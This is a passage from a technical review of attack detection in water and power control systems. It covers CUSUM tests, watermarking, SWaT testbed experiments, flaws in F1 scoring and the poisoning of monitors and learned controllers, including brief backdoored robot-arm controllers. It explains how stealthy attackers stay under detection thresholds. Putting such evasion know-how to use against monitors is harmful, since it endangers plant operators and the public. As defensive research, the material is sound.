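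This is consistent with the impossibility result because the live readings add information from outside the dataset. The method requires that the plant's full state can be worked out from the protected sensors.

Shinohara and colleagues tested Secure DeePC on a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The dataset covered 12 seconds of operation. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but those of the cart's velocity were poisoned. They ran 20 trials with each of three controllers. A standard version of DeePC that used all the records became unstable in every trial. A version that used only the protected records followed its target well but exceeded the velocity limit. Secure DeePC exceeded that limit slightly at the start and then stayed within all the limits.

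The simulation had no measurement noise, which is probably why a random signal of at most 0.0001 was enough, even though commands could go up to 5. With noise, the controller can no longer reconstruct the records exactly, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

The method also assumes that live readings are accurate. If an attacker falsified them while the controller was learning the relationship, the controller would learn a false one and repair the records incorrectly. Secure DeePC therefore protects a plant whose stored records may be corrupted but whose sensors are reliable, and it would not help with the drifting gauge described earlier.

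### One dishonest sensor among many

Many live sensors alone do not make a monitor safe. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) studies sensors that all observe the same change and report to a control centre. One of them, which the centre cannot identify, may send any values, an arbitrary failure that computer scientists call "Byzantine".

If no sensor's readings have been falsified, the best method is to add the evidence from all the sensors into one CUSUM. Suppose 12 sensors each take a reading every second, and the change shifts each sensor's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. With a threshold set for one false alarm a year, the paper's formulas give an average detection delay of just under four minutes.

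One compromised sensor can ruin this arrangement by reporting a change that has not happened. In the paper's example, the total then climbs as fast as it would after a real change, and the monitor raises a false alarm about every four minutes. Raising the threshold is a poor solution because detection then takes much longer. When no sensor is compromised, a small increase makes false alarms much rarer, since ordinary noise very rarely reaches a high threshold. But a compromised sensor pushes the total up steadily, so the threshold has to grow in proportion to the required time between false alarms, and the detection delay grows in the same proportion instead of logarithmically. In the example with 12 sensors, getting back to one false alarm a year would lengthen the delay to more than four months.

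Bayraktar and Lai propose two schemes that restore logarithmic growth whatever the dishonest sensor sends. In the "second-alarm" scheme, each sensor runs its own CUSUM, and the control centre acts only when a second sensor raises an alarm. One dishonest sensor therefore cannot trigger action alone or prevent it by staying silent. The group-wise scheme divides the sensors into three groups, runs one CUSUM for each group and acts when two groups have raised an alarm. The group-wise scheme is faster because each group combines the evidence from several sensors.

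For the 12 sensors, the paper's upper bounds on the delay are about 90 minutes for the second-alarm scheme and about 22 minutes for the group-wise scheme. The group-wise scheme has to send every reading to the control centre, whereas the second-alarm scheme needs only a one-bit message from each sensor that raises an alarm. Two groups would not be enough, because the dishonest sensor could stop its own group from raising an alarm if the centre required alarms from both, and could cause false alarms if the centre required only one.

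The second-alarm scheme also works with several dishonest sensors, as long as fewer than half of all the sensors might be dishonest. The centre waits for one more alarm than the maximum number of dishonest sensors.

Both schemes look for a change that all the sensors can observe, such as contamination spreading through a reservoir. By design, they do not respond if the only change is that one gauge starts giving false readings. A plant that uses them would still need to compare its sensors with one another.

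### Adding a signal that false readings lack

The monitors described so far passively check the readings for evidence. Physical watermarking creates evidence by adding a small random signal, known only to the defender, to the control input. In the water tank, the controller could vary the inlet flow slightly at random, which would make the real level rise and fall a little. If someone had replaced the gauge's readings with invented or previously recorded ones, the false readings would not follow the current variations.

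*Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) combined this idea with CUSUM. Its test uses the residuals and the watermark together, whereas some earlier methods used only the residuals. Knowing the watermark gives the test more evidence per reading, and when false alarms are rare, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the evidence per reading.

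Suppose the false readings match the real ones in every statistical respect except their response to the watermark. If that response is a tenth as large as the noise in the residuals, each reading provides roughly as much evidence as a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Lorden's formula gave a detection delay of about an hour for a shift of that size. Without the watermark, the monitor might never detect the false readings.

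The watermark makes control slightly worse because it disturbs the plant even when there is no attack. Naha and colleagues measure this effect with a standard index that combines the squared deviations from the target with the squared control effort. Doubling the watermark's power roughly halves the detection delay but doubles the increase in the index. For plants with several inputs and one sensor, they show how to divide the watermark among the inputs to get the most evidence for a given increase in the index. They also cite an earlier design that reduces the increase by applying the watermark periodically.

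The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the plant's model, the control rule and the statistics of the noise, but cannot see the commands. It also assumes that the attacker replaces the real readings entirely with false ones whose statistics stay constant over time. A gauge that has merely drifted still responds to the watermark, so its error would not show up as a missing response.

Watermarking also stops working if the attacker can alter the commands as well as the readings. For that case, Griffioen and colleagues describe a "moving target" defence, in which the defender secretly keeps changing some of the physical parameters of the system or of an extra subsystem attached to it. The attacker must then fake the readings using an outdated model. Both defences depend on a random number generator to produce the secret changes, and an attacker who could predict its output could make the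 false readings respond correctly.

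## Testbed experiments: how much damage an undetected attacker can do

The theoretical limits on undetected damage come from mathematical models, which leave out much of what happens in real pipes and pumps. Researchers measure such damage on real equipment using a testbed, a small working plant they can disturb on purpose.

### The SWaT testbed

Many of these experiments took place at SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It is a small version of a city's treatment plant and produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its six stages. The plant stores raw water, doses it with chemicals, filters out fine solids, destroys the remaining chlorine with ultraviolet light, removes dissolved impurities by forcing the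 water through a membrane, and stores the clean water.

In December 2015, Goh and colleagues ran the plant continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the team attacked it during the other four. The team counted 36 attacks, but *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the dataset page from iTrust, the research centre behind the testbed, reports 41. In one attack, 12 minutes of false level readings disturbed a tank so much that its data took nearly two hours to settle. In another, a false reading kept a pump running for about seven minutes while the tank's actual level fell below its low mark. A longer attack would have emptied the tank and damaged the pump.

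A testbed has delays and noise that the researcher did not choose, whereas a simulated plant follows equations the researcher wrote, often the same ones the monitor uses. In SWaT's acidity stage, for example, the water responds 35 time steps after the acid pump starts but only 20 after it stops, and Urbina and colleagues had to find both delays by observing the process.

Researchers cannot let an attack on a testbed run until something breaks. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes 24 manipulations that researchers ran on an operational testbed. Nineteen had a real effect on the plant, three turned out not to be attacks, and two had no visible effect in the three or four minutes allowed. The researchers stopped one trial after two minutes because a tank might have overflowed. A manipulation that takes weeks to cause harm would look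 harmless in a trial this short.

### Measuring damage instead of detections

Urbina and colleagues began their 2016 study with a conventional test of SWaT's acidity stage. A pump adds hydrochloric acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Below a pH of 5, the water damages the membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

In the first attack, false pH readings kept the pump running until the water was dangerously acidic. A stateless test and a CUSUM, both set to a false alarm probability of 1%, raised alarms. In the second, the pump kept running while it was reported as off, and only the CUSUM raised an alarm. The CUSUM also detected several more attacks that the team chose at random, so by the usual measure its detection rate was 100%.

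The paper argues that this result means little, because none of those attacks was designed with the monitor in mind. It instead assumes an attacker who knows the plant's model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below the threshold. No monitor detects such an attacker, so detection rates cannot be used to compare monitors.

Their replacement measures the damage an undetected attacker can do. The engineer picks a variable that matters for safety, such as the pH, and works out how far the attacker can push it per unit of time. Plotting this against the mean time between false alarms gives a curve for each monitor. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets the attacker do more damage without being detected. One monitor is better than another if it allows less damage at the same frequency of false alarms. The engineer has to work out the worst attack again for every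 threshold, whereas conventional comparisons reuse the same attacks.

No single setting is good for measuring both false alarms and the damage an undetected attack can do. Data from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but researchers aren't allowed to attack the plant. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms depend on invented noise. A testbed is a compromise between the two. Urbina and colleagues used all three, which none of the earlier work in their review had done.

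### Acidity and water level on the testbed

With the new measure, the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of test. The team compared three models for predicting the pH, each with a CUSUM test. With a linear model, the undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 within four minutes, although a simpler linear model had been enough to catch every attack in the conventional evaluation. With either of two larger, nonlinear models, the pH stayed above 5 for those four minutes.

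None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely. Across a range of thresholds, the attacker needed more than five minutes to reach pH 5 against the largest model and less than three against the other two. The middle model did badly in this comparison but well in the other, presumably because the thresholds differed.

For the water tank described earlier, the team measured damage as the gap between the real water level and the reported one. The tank overflows if this gap reaches 30 cm by the time the reading hits the high mark. The team tried 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, a lot of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. With the CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any overflow.

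Both tests used the same model of the tank, so the difference came from the test alone. But the false alarm figure is rough, because it comes from eight hours of normal running, in which a monitor with that average would raise only about three false alarms.

### A live water system and a simulated power grid

To get realistic false alarms, Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 GB of network traffic at a large working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. They calculated the effect of ten-minute undetected attacks on the recorded signals without interfering with the plant. They focused on the 3.2% of signals that varied continuously.

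The CUSUM again limited the damage better than the stateless test did. As in Murguia and Ruths's analysis, raising the CUSUM's threshold made little difference, whereas the stateless test allowed more damage as its threshold rose.

The team also found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs of signals. When the model used one signal to help predict a closely correlated one, an attacker who could falsify only one of the two could do less damage. On the paper's plots, the CUSUM's curves lie between about 90 and 160 units per second, while the stateless test's curves require a scale that runs to 800.

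The third setting was a simulation of a power grid that should run at 60 Hz. The attacker controlled the equipment that adjusts the power supply, which would have been too dangerous to try on real machines. The team compared autoregressive models, which predict a signal from its own recent values, with state-space models, which also use the controller's commands. State-space models reduced the undetected deviation by roughly a factor of ten. The plots show deviations of up to about 20 Hz with autoregressive models and up to about 0.7 Hz with state-space models. The team reports that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can cause irreparable damage to generators, so even the better model did not guarantee safety at every threshold.

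The type of controller also affected the damage. With proportional control, which reacts only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz for as long as the attack lasted. Adding integral control, which accumulates past errors, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, although the temporary deviation could be larger. Integral control did not help when the attacker falsified the frequency readings, because the controller then accumulated errors calculated from the false readings. Not every generator can use integral control, since several such controllers working in parallel can make a grid unstable.

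Attacks on equipment were harder to hide than false readings. An attacker who falsifies a sensor chooses what the monitor receives, but the effect of manipulating a generator also depends on how much electricity people use. The simulated attacker knew future demand exactly, so real attacks should do less damage.

These experiments are better evidence for ranking monitors than for configuring one. The longest plotted times between false alarms are only about two minutes for the acidity stage, six minutes for the grid and 17 minutes for the water utility, all too short for operators to work with. The attacks were also short, lasting from a few minutes to 40, and a threshold that prevents an overflow in 40 minutes may not do so over several weeks. For slow manipulation, total deviation or accumulated product loss would be a more useful measure than damage per minute, and the paper encourages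 engineers to choose a measure that suits their plant.

### Catching an attack at the next tank

In *Multistage Downstream Attack Detection in a Cyber Physical System*, Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues tested whether a monitor further along the process could catch an attack that a local one missed. They used two SWaT tanks, the first feeding the second, and falsified only the first tank's gauge. Each tank had a stateless test and a CUSUM.

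A constant error of 1 cm set off the first tank's stateless test immediately and the second tank's 17 seconds later. When the team tailored the false readings to evade the first tank's stateless test, that tank's CUSUM test still raised an alarm, as did both tests at the second tank. When the readings evaded both tests at the first tank, monitoring at the second tank still caught the attack.

A single estimator predicted the levels of both tanks and used both gauges to correct both predictions. The false readings from the first tank therefore shifted the predicted level of the second, which then no longer matched the second tank's gauge, even though that gauge was accurate throughout.

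This is encouraging for plants whose stages share the same water, and it needs no new sensors. But the attacker had tailored the readings only to the first tank's tests, and an attacker who knew about the second tank's tests could have accounted for those too. The monitors were also very sensitive, raising false alarms on roughly 2.5% to 4% of readings, or about one every 25 to 40 seconds at one reading a second.

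### Recent measurements of delay

Several newer experiments measure the detection delay directly. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares three detectors on one recorded SWaT attack that manipulated water levels for more than eight minutes. The paper's own detector uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity in Lorden's formula, to measure how far recent readings have moved from normal ones. It raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, while two neural-network detectors took 88 and 112.5 seconds. The paper concludes that the earlier alarm prevents physical damage. A recording cannot establish this, because the recorded plant cannot respond to an alarm. Raising the alarm about 45 seconds before the faster neural network would matter only if the damage would have happened between the two alarms.

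CUSUM does not always give the shortest detection delay in practice. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) compares it with PASAD, a method that learns the typical patterns in a signal and measures how far recent readings depart from them. The paper sets each method's threshold just above the highest value it produced in attack-free runs. In what appears to be a simulated plant, PASAD raised an alarm shortly after a covert manipulation began, while CUSUM took much longer and barely crossed its threshold. The proof that CUSUM is optimal assumes exactly known distributions, so this result does not contradict it.

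The speed of the manipulation also affects whether it is detected. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated a power grid in which false readings gradually shifted the estimated voltage angle, which helps determine how power flows. The readings were consistent with the grid's equations, so ordinary residuals did not reveal the manipulation. One monitor predicted each new estimate from the recent trend and applied a CUSUM to the prediction errors. If the false readings changed slowly enough, the trend followed them and the errors disappeared.

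A second monitor learned which combinations of values occur in normal operation and measured how far the current estimate was from all of them. It had no trend to update, so slowing the manipulation could not make it adapt to the change. Both monitors had a target false alarm rate of 5%. The second detected every trial in which the angle moved by 0.05 degrees or more per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, the slowest rate, it detected 48% of trials, compared with 14% for the trend-based monitor. A real change in how the grid operates could presumably also trigger the second monitor.

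Other recent work measures how many attacks a detector catches. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on attacks generated by a program, and updated it as the program found new ones. The detector caught 38 of 44 test attacks on a real robot-arm workstation and 89 of 103 on a simulated chemical plant. The attacks on the robot arm were meant to halt it or make it pause suddenly, which people nearby would probably notice without a detector.

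### Why high scores say little about slow attacks

Designers test most detectors only on recordings, such as the SWaT dataset, and never on a testbed. They then publish a score, usually F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

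F1 does not depend on when the alarm comes. If an attack lasts an hour, a detector that flags the first half-hour gets the same score as one that flags the second. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection published up to 2021. Of the measures these papers used, 89.8% treated readings as separate points, without regard to their order. Only 48 papers reported detection delay.

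F1 also gives long attacks more weight, whether or not they do more harm. Lamberts and colleagues found that a single attack accounts for 63% of all attack readings in the SWaT dataset. One neural-network detector had poor recall mainly because it missed this attack, though it caught most of the others. The dataset has one reading a second and about 55,000 attack readings, so the attack must have lasted almost ten hours. This conflicts with Goh and colleagues' statement that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour.

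A common scoring rule called point adjustment makes the problem worse. It gives a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags any single reading during the attack, on the reasoning that one alarm is enough to make an operator investigate. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi et al., 2022) showed that random guessing does extremely well under this rule. On SWaT, random scores had an F1 of 0.216 without the adjustment and 0.969 with it, compared with an adjusted F1 of 0.935 for the best of the seven published detectors in the paper's comparison.

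Suppose a detector flags each reading at random with a probability of 0.5%. During a ten-minute attack with one reading a second, the chance that it flags at least one reading is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. The rule then counts all 600 readings as correct, while only 0.5% of normal readings count as errors. If 12% of readings belong to attacks, as in SWaT, the adjusted F1 is about 0.96. An operator would get a false alarm every 200 seconds on average, and the alarms would give no indication of whether an attack was under way.

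In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a random detector beat the paper's best method on three datasets under point adjustment, including SWaT. On a water distribution dataset, the random detector scored 0.96 while flagging only 0.17% of readings.

Even without point adjustment, a detector may score well because the attacks are easy to see. Kim and colleagues note that sudden, large deviations are the most common type of anomaly in the benchmark datasets. They tested an untrained neural network with random weights, whose anomaly score depends almost entirely on how large the readings are. It reached an F1 of 0.789 on SWaT, higher than five of the seven published detectors. A detector that mainly responds to large values would be little help against a slow manipulation, which keeps the readings close to normal for most of its course. Later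 SWaT recordings do not provide slow attacks for testing either. According to iTrust, the July 2019 recording fits six attacks into one hour, and the 105-hour recording from December 2023 contains no attacks.

Shuffling a recording before splitting it into training and test data can also inflate a detector's score, because the detector trains on moments just before and after the ones it is tested on. Hoque and colleagues measured this effect using a dataset of recorded attacks on power-grid equipment. The average F1 was 0.96 with shuffling, but 0.88 when they trained only on earlier data and tested on later data. The lower figure is the relevant one because a plant's monitor can't train on future readings.

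A further problem is that recorded attacks stay the same whichever monitor the researcher tests, so they cannot show what an attacker would do after learning the monitor's threshold. No scoring rule can fix this. Urbina and colleagues designed their damage measure for attackers who know the threshold.

### Proposed replacements

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter version of point adjustment, PA%K, which credits a detector with a whole attack only if it flags more than K% of the readings in that attack. They suggest averaging the score over every K from 0 to 100. On SWaT, a trained network had an average score of 0.88, and random guessing had 0.41. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also recommends PA%K for applications where isolated alarms have little value, because it gives no credit for accidental hits.

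PA%K still does not reward early detection. With K set at 10, an alarm that started eight hours into a ten-hour attack and continued to the end would get full credit. A monitor that raised one alarm in the first minute and then reset, as a CUSUM commonly does, would get none.

Some replacement scores can rate random guessing highly. Affiliation scores give credit for alarms close in time to an attack. When Lamberts and colleagues tried them on SWaT, a detector that raised alarms at random got a better affiliation F1 than two real detectors. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested a wider set of replacements on six other benchmarks, mainly a collection of 250 recordings. With a single run, random guessing came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of these recordings, whichever replacement score was used. But researchers often run a method several times and publish the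 best result. When Lyu took the best of 41 random attempts, that share rose to 98% for affiliation F1 but stayed at 14% or less for PA%K. Lyu therefore recommends publishing single-run scores or stating the number of attempts.

Other proposals account for delay. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gives a detector less credit the later it first detects an attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a rule that gives credit only if the alarm comes within the first k readings of an attack, and another that credits only the part of the attack after the first alarm. The second rule suits harm that builds up steadily, such as lost product, because an earlier alarm prevents more of it.

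The rule with a limit of k readings is closest to what an operator needs, because k can serve as a deadline, as in transient change detection. To set that deadline, someone would first have to work out how long each recorded attack takes to cause harm, which requires knowledge of the plant as well as the data. The old rule, point adjustment, is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) acknowledges that it can overestimate performance but still reports it alongside the ordinary F1 and PA%K.

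## Experiments in which training data are corrupted

A monitor fitted to data goes out of date as pumps wear, filters clog and operators change their routines. Unless engineers refit it to recent data, it raises more and more false alarms. But repeated refitting can also train it to classify a slow manipulation as normal.

Suppose a monitor compares two gauges in the water tank and raises an alarm when the difference between them is 5 cm away from its usual value. The gauge that the controller uses starts to drift by 1 cm a day. If the usual value is fixed, the alarm goes off on the fifth day. If the monitor recalculates the usual value every day as the average of the previous seven days, the difference never gets more than 4 cm from that average, so the alarm never goes off and the tank still overflows after 30 days.

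Never retraining the monitor can be just as bad. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite earlier work with two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The plant had changed so much between recordings that a monitor trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it. *METANOIA* (2025) describes both problems for monitors of computers. Changes in behaviour cause an unacceptable number of false alarms, but simply letting the monitor keep learning weakens its ability to detect intrusions.

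*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review of power-grid monitoring, gives the usual advice, which is to prioritise recent data when they conflict with past assumptions. This is sensible for genuine drift, but it also gives priority to false readings that conflict with those assumptions.

### Poisoned monitors

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that corrupted training data could distort what a monitor of computer network traffic classified as normal, and presented a defence. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of signals that account for most normal variation, and flagged traffic that did not fit them as suspicious.

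The first results for industrial plants were more reassuring. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal readings and reproduce them. It reproduces unfamiliar readings badly, and the error is the residual. On recordings from the SWaT water treatment testbed, the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai found that such monitors were less robust. They assumed an attacker who could falsify one sensor and knew everything about the monitor. The plant retrained the monitor only on readings that had raised no alarm, but small changes could still get through. With short sequences of readings, poisoned data could make the monitor accept all seven of the SWaT attacks they chose. The two attacks that changed a level reading gradually were the easiest to hide because their residuals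 were already small.

They tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** Poisoning then took more corrupted data and often failed. On the SWaT recordings, the threshold could go down to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences.** A monitor that judges more readings together is harder to mislead. This reduced its F1 score on the SWaT attacks by only 2% to 4%.
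- **Two monitors in parallel.** One used short sequences and the other long ones, and either could raise the alarm. In one test on artificial signals, misleading both took 62 corrupted samples, compared with eight for the short-sequence monitor alone and five for the other.

None of these defences is complete. With half the default threshold and sequences of ten or more readings, the monitor kept detecting one of the two gradual attacks but still learned to accept the other. The defences mainly force the attacker to supply more false data. In many tests the attacker needed more false data than there was original training data, which would give operators more time to notice the attack and the plant more time to change in ways that spoil it.

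The experiments above used recordings, in which the plant cannot react. A follow-up, *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, used a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 20 controllers. The researchers ran four attacks that each ended in a safety shutdown. Without poisoning, the monitor raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none in three of the attacks and seven in the other, all too close to the shutdown to be useful as a warning.

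The attack was nevertheless harder to carry out on the simulated plant than on a recording. The plant's controllers responded to the false readings, which changed other signals the monitor was watching. This suggests monitoring the signals that respond to a sensor as well as the sensor itself. The poisoning could also shut the plant down too early, and the same manipulation could succeed or fail depending on when it started. The attacker still succeeded in all four cases, but had complete knowledge of the monitor.

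### Eleven monitors trained on contaminated records

Readings from an attack can also end up among the normal training data by accident, for example when someone mislabels an archive or merges two files carelessly. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how this affects eleven kinds of monitor, all trained on SWaT recordings.

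They contaminated the normal training data in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack readings, by adding the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, and by adding random noise to some of the normal readings. The amount was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal data. For the full training set, 1% is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of recording. After training, they set each monitor's alarm threshold on clean data and tested the monitor on other clean data. They repeated everything with three random seeds, for a total of 429 runs.

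The table shows each monitor's results with clean training data, followed by the largest fall in F1 under any kind and amount of contamination.

| Monitor | What it measures | F1, clean | Attack readings missed, clean | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of training readings nearby | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
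| Angle-based detection | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Misfit with the main combinations of signals | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
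| Histograms | Rarity of each value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Clusters | Distance from the main groups of readings | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of normal data | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The LSTM autoencoder (a neural network for sequences) was the best monitor on clean data, but its F1 score fell from 0.881 to 0.440 when the training data was corrupted with 1% randomly chosen attack readings. Local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to 0.398, nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.335, and angle-based detection from 0.874 to 0.305. Random guessing scores about 0.22 on SWaT. The simpler autoencoder declined more gradually, reaching 0.566 at 10% corruption.

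At the other extreme, contamination never lowered the isolation forest's average F1. But the isolation forest missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data, about twice as many as the LSTM autoencoder. An operator would choose the LSTM autoencoder if they could vouch for the training records, and would otherwise do better with a method that contamination affects less. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as a compromise. Both missed about 30% of attack readings with clean training data, but their performance fell little under contamination and they trained in seconds.

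The split arises from how each method uses the training data. A nearest-neighbour monitor flags a reading if nothing in the training data resembles it, so a few attack readings are enough to make similar ones look normal. PCA and histograms summarise the whole dataset, and 1% of it barely changes the summary. Each of the isolation forest's 100 decision trees is built from only 256 training readings, and at 1% contamination two or three of those would come from attacks.

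The collapse would probably be less severe in a plant. For most of the monitors, Ozbek and colleagues randomly assigned individual readings to the training or test set, so the contaminating readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often from less than a minute away. The training data for a nearest-neighbour monitor therefore contained near-copies of the attacks it was supposed to find. Detection would presumably suffer less in a plant that had mislabelled one old attack and then faced a different one.

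In other respects, the results may be too favourable. The researchers chose each threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which few plants have. They also did not tailor the contamination to any monitor, so PCA's good result does not contradict Rubinstein and colleagues, who studied attackers who targeted PCA. Random noise had almost no effect on any monitor, but it pushes values up as often as down. The experiment did not include a drifting gauge, whose errors are all in the same direction.

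The study also used only one dataset and did not measure detection delay. A fall in F1 from 0.88 to 0.44 could mean that the monitor missed some attacks completely or that it detected most of them late.

### Poisoned controllers

The same dilemma arises when a learned controller keeps learning in service. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool a building. It chooses valve positions every five minutes and updates its rule for choosing them every night from the building's data. Built-in limits restrict what it can do to the valves, and a second learned model checks whether the controller helped by estimating what would have happened without it. If a temperature sensor drifted, the false readings could enter the data used for both the rule and the check.

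There is much less experimental evidence on poisoned controllers than on poisoned monitors, and little of it comes from infrastructure. Some studies measure only the damage that poisoning causes. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, 2025) compared how well three kinds of learned power-grid optimiser withstand corrupted training data. The results are useful for choosing an optimiser, but the study did not test whether anyone would notice the corruption.

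Shinohara and colleagues proved that no test on unprotected training records alone can certify them as clean. A trusted outside reference helps, but may not be enough. In simulated control tasks, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that subtle poisoning of a learned model got past the residual and CUSUM checks they tried (*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*).

Another approach is to limit the effect of bad data without identifying them. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) simulates four small power grids whose controllers learn separately and share updates through a central server. One compromised grid could send a harmful update to all the others, so the server discards the highest and lowest values for each number in the update and averages the rest. It also gives less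 weight to grids whose monitors raise many false alarms.

They report that this protected the shared learning in simulation. The theoretical guarantee they cite holds only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are dishonest. With four grids, that means none can be, so only the simulation supports the claim that the method tolerates one dishonest grid. The weighting also relies on scores that each grid reports about itself. Each grid separately runs four tests on its own measurements, including a CUSUM test for slow drifts, and sets the tests' thresholds during a warm-up period. If the measurements were already false during the warm-up, the thresholds would be wrong.

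Researchers have had more success in detecting bad behaviour once it starts. *TMT* (2026) tested a monitor on a real robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The arm's learned controllers had a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The monitor learned from normal runs of two tasks, and the researchers tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. It detected every malicious run and flagged no normal ones, while one competing method detected no malicious runs. With so few runs, however, a false alarm rate of 2% or 3% could easily have gone unseen.

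*BehaviorGuard* (2026) also looks for backdoors in a controller's behaviour and reports a stable detection signal, but it was tested on video games and other standard multi-agent benchmarks. In both studies, the trigger switches the bad behaviour on suddenly. A controller whose rule had shifted slightly at each of fifty updates would show no sudden change for a monitor to detect.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can also check its readings against what it has learned. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses this check when an attacker watches the plant, learns to imitate it and then replaces the real readings with false ones.

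During training, the controller estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total score it can expect from then on. This value should equal, on average, the immediate score plus the value of the next situation, slightly discounted because it lies in the future. If the attacker's imitation is imperfect, this equality no longer holds. The method averages the discrepancy for each combination of situation and action, and raises an alarm if the largest average exceeds a limit. It does not need a separate model of the plant.

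This can guarantee detection without false alarms only if the controller knows the plant well enough compared with the attacker. The smallest discrepancy caused by the attacker's mistakes must be more than 2(1 + d) times the largest error in the controller's own values, where d is the discount. For a typical discount of 0.9, that is 3.8 times. Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the training time the controller needs grows in proportion to the time the attacker has spent watching.

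The guarantee holds only as readings accumulate without limit, so it does not give a detection delay in hours. It also assumes that the controller's original training was sound, because a controller trained on poisoned data would check new readings against poisoned values.

Some attacks leave the readings accurate and do not show in the plant's behaviour. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned control of mobile phone networks, cites an experiment by Alimohammadi and colleagues in which a detector caught between 62% and 99% of false measurements, depending on how exaggerated they were. The paper's own analysis instead considers an attacker who creates real traffic, which the network then reports accurately. It proves that below a certain size this traffic looks identical to ordinary demand, so no detector can tell them apart, however much training data it has. The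 same problem could presumably arise in a water or power network, where customers' demand also drives the controller.

These studies provide very little evidence about plant controllers whose training data are corrupted in small steps over months. The robot-arm experiment comes closest to real equipment, but it involved sudden changes. Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to detect gradual poisoning of a controller in a working plant.

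### Telling drift from attack

When a monitor reports a slow change, someone has to decide whether wear or manipulation caused it before retraining a model on the same data.

One safeguard is a frozen reference model, which engineers fit once to data they trust and never update, so it cannot learn to accept a manipulation. In the simulated power grid described earlier, the monitor with a fixed baseline for normal operation caught far more of the slowest manipulations than the one that followed the recent trend. However, a frozen reference can reveal that the plant has changed but cannot identify the cause.

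*Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) applies a sequential test to the differences between a plant and its digital twin, a software model that runs alongside it. The method does not classify inconsistencies as harmless or hostile. It relies on attacks causing persistent deviations that harmless degradation cannot explain. This is reasonable for late or missing data, the degradation covered in the paper, but a worn valve also causes persistent deviations.

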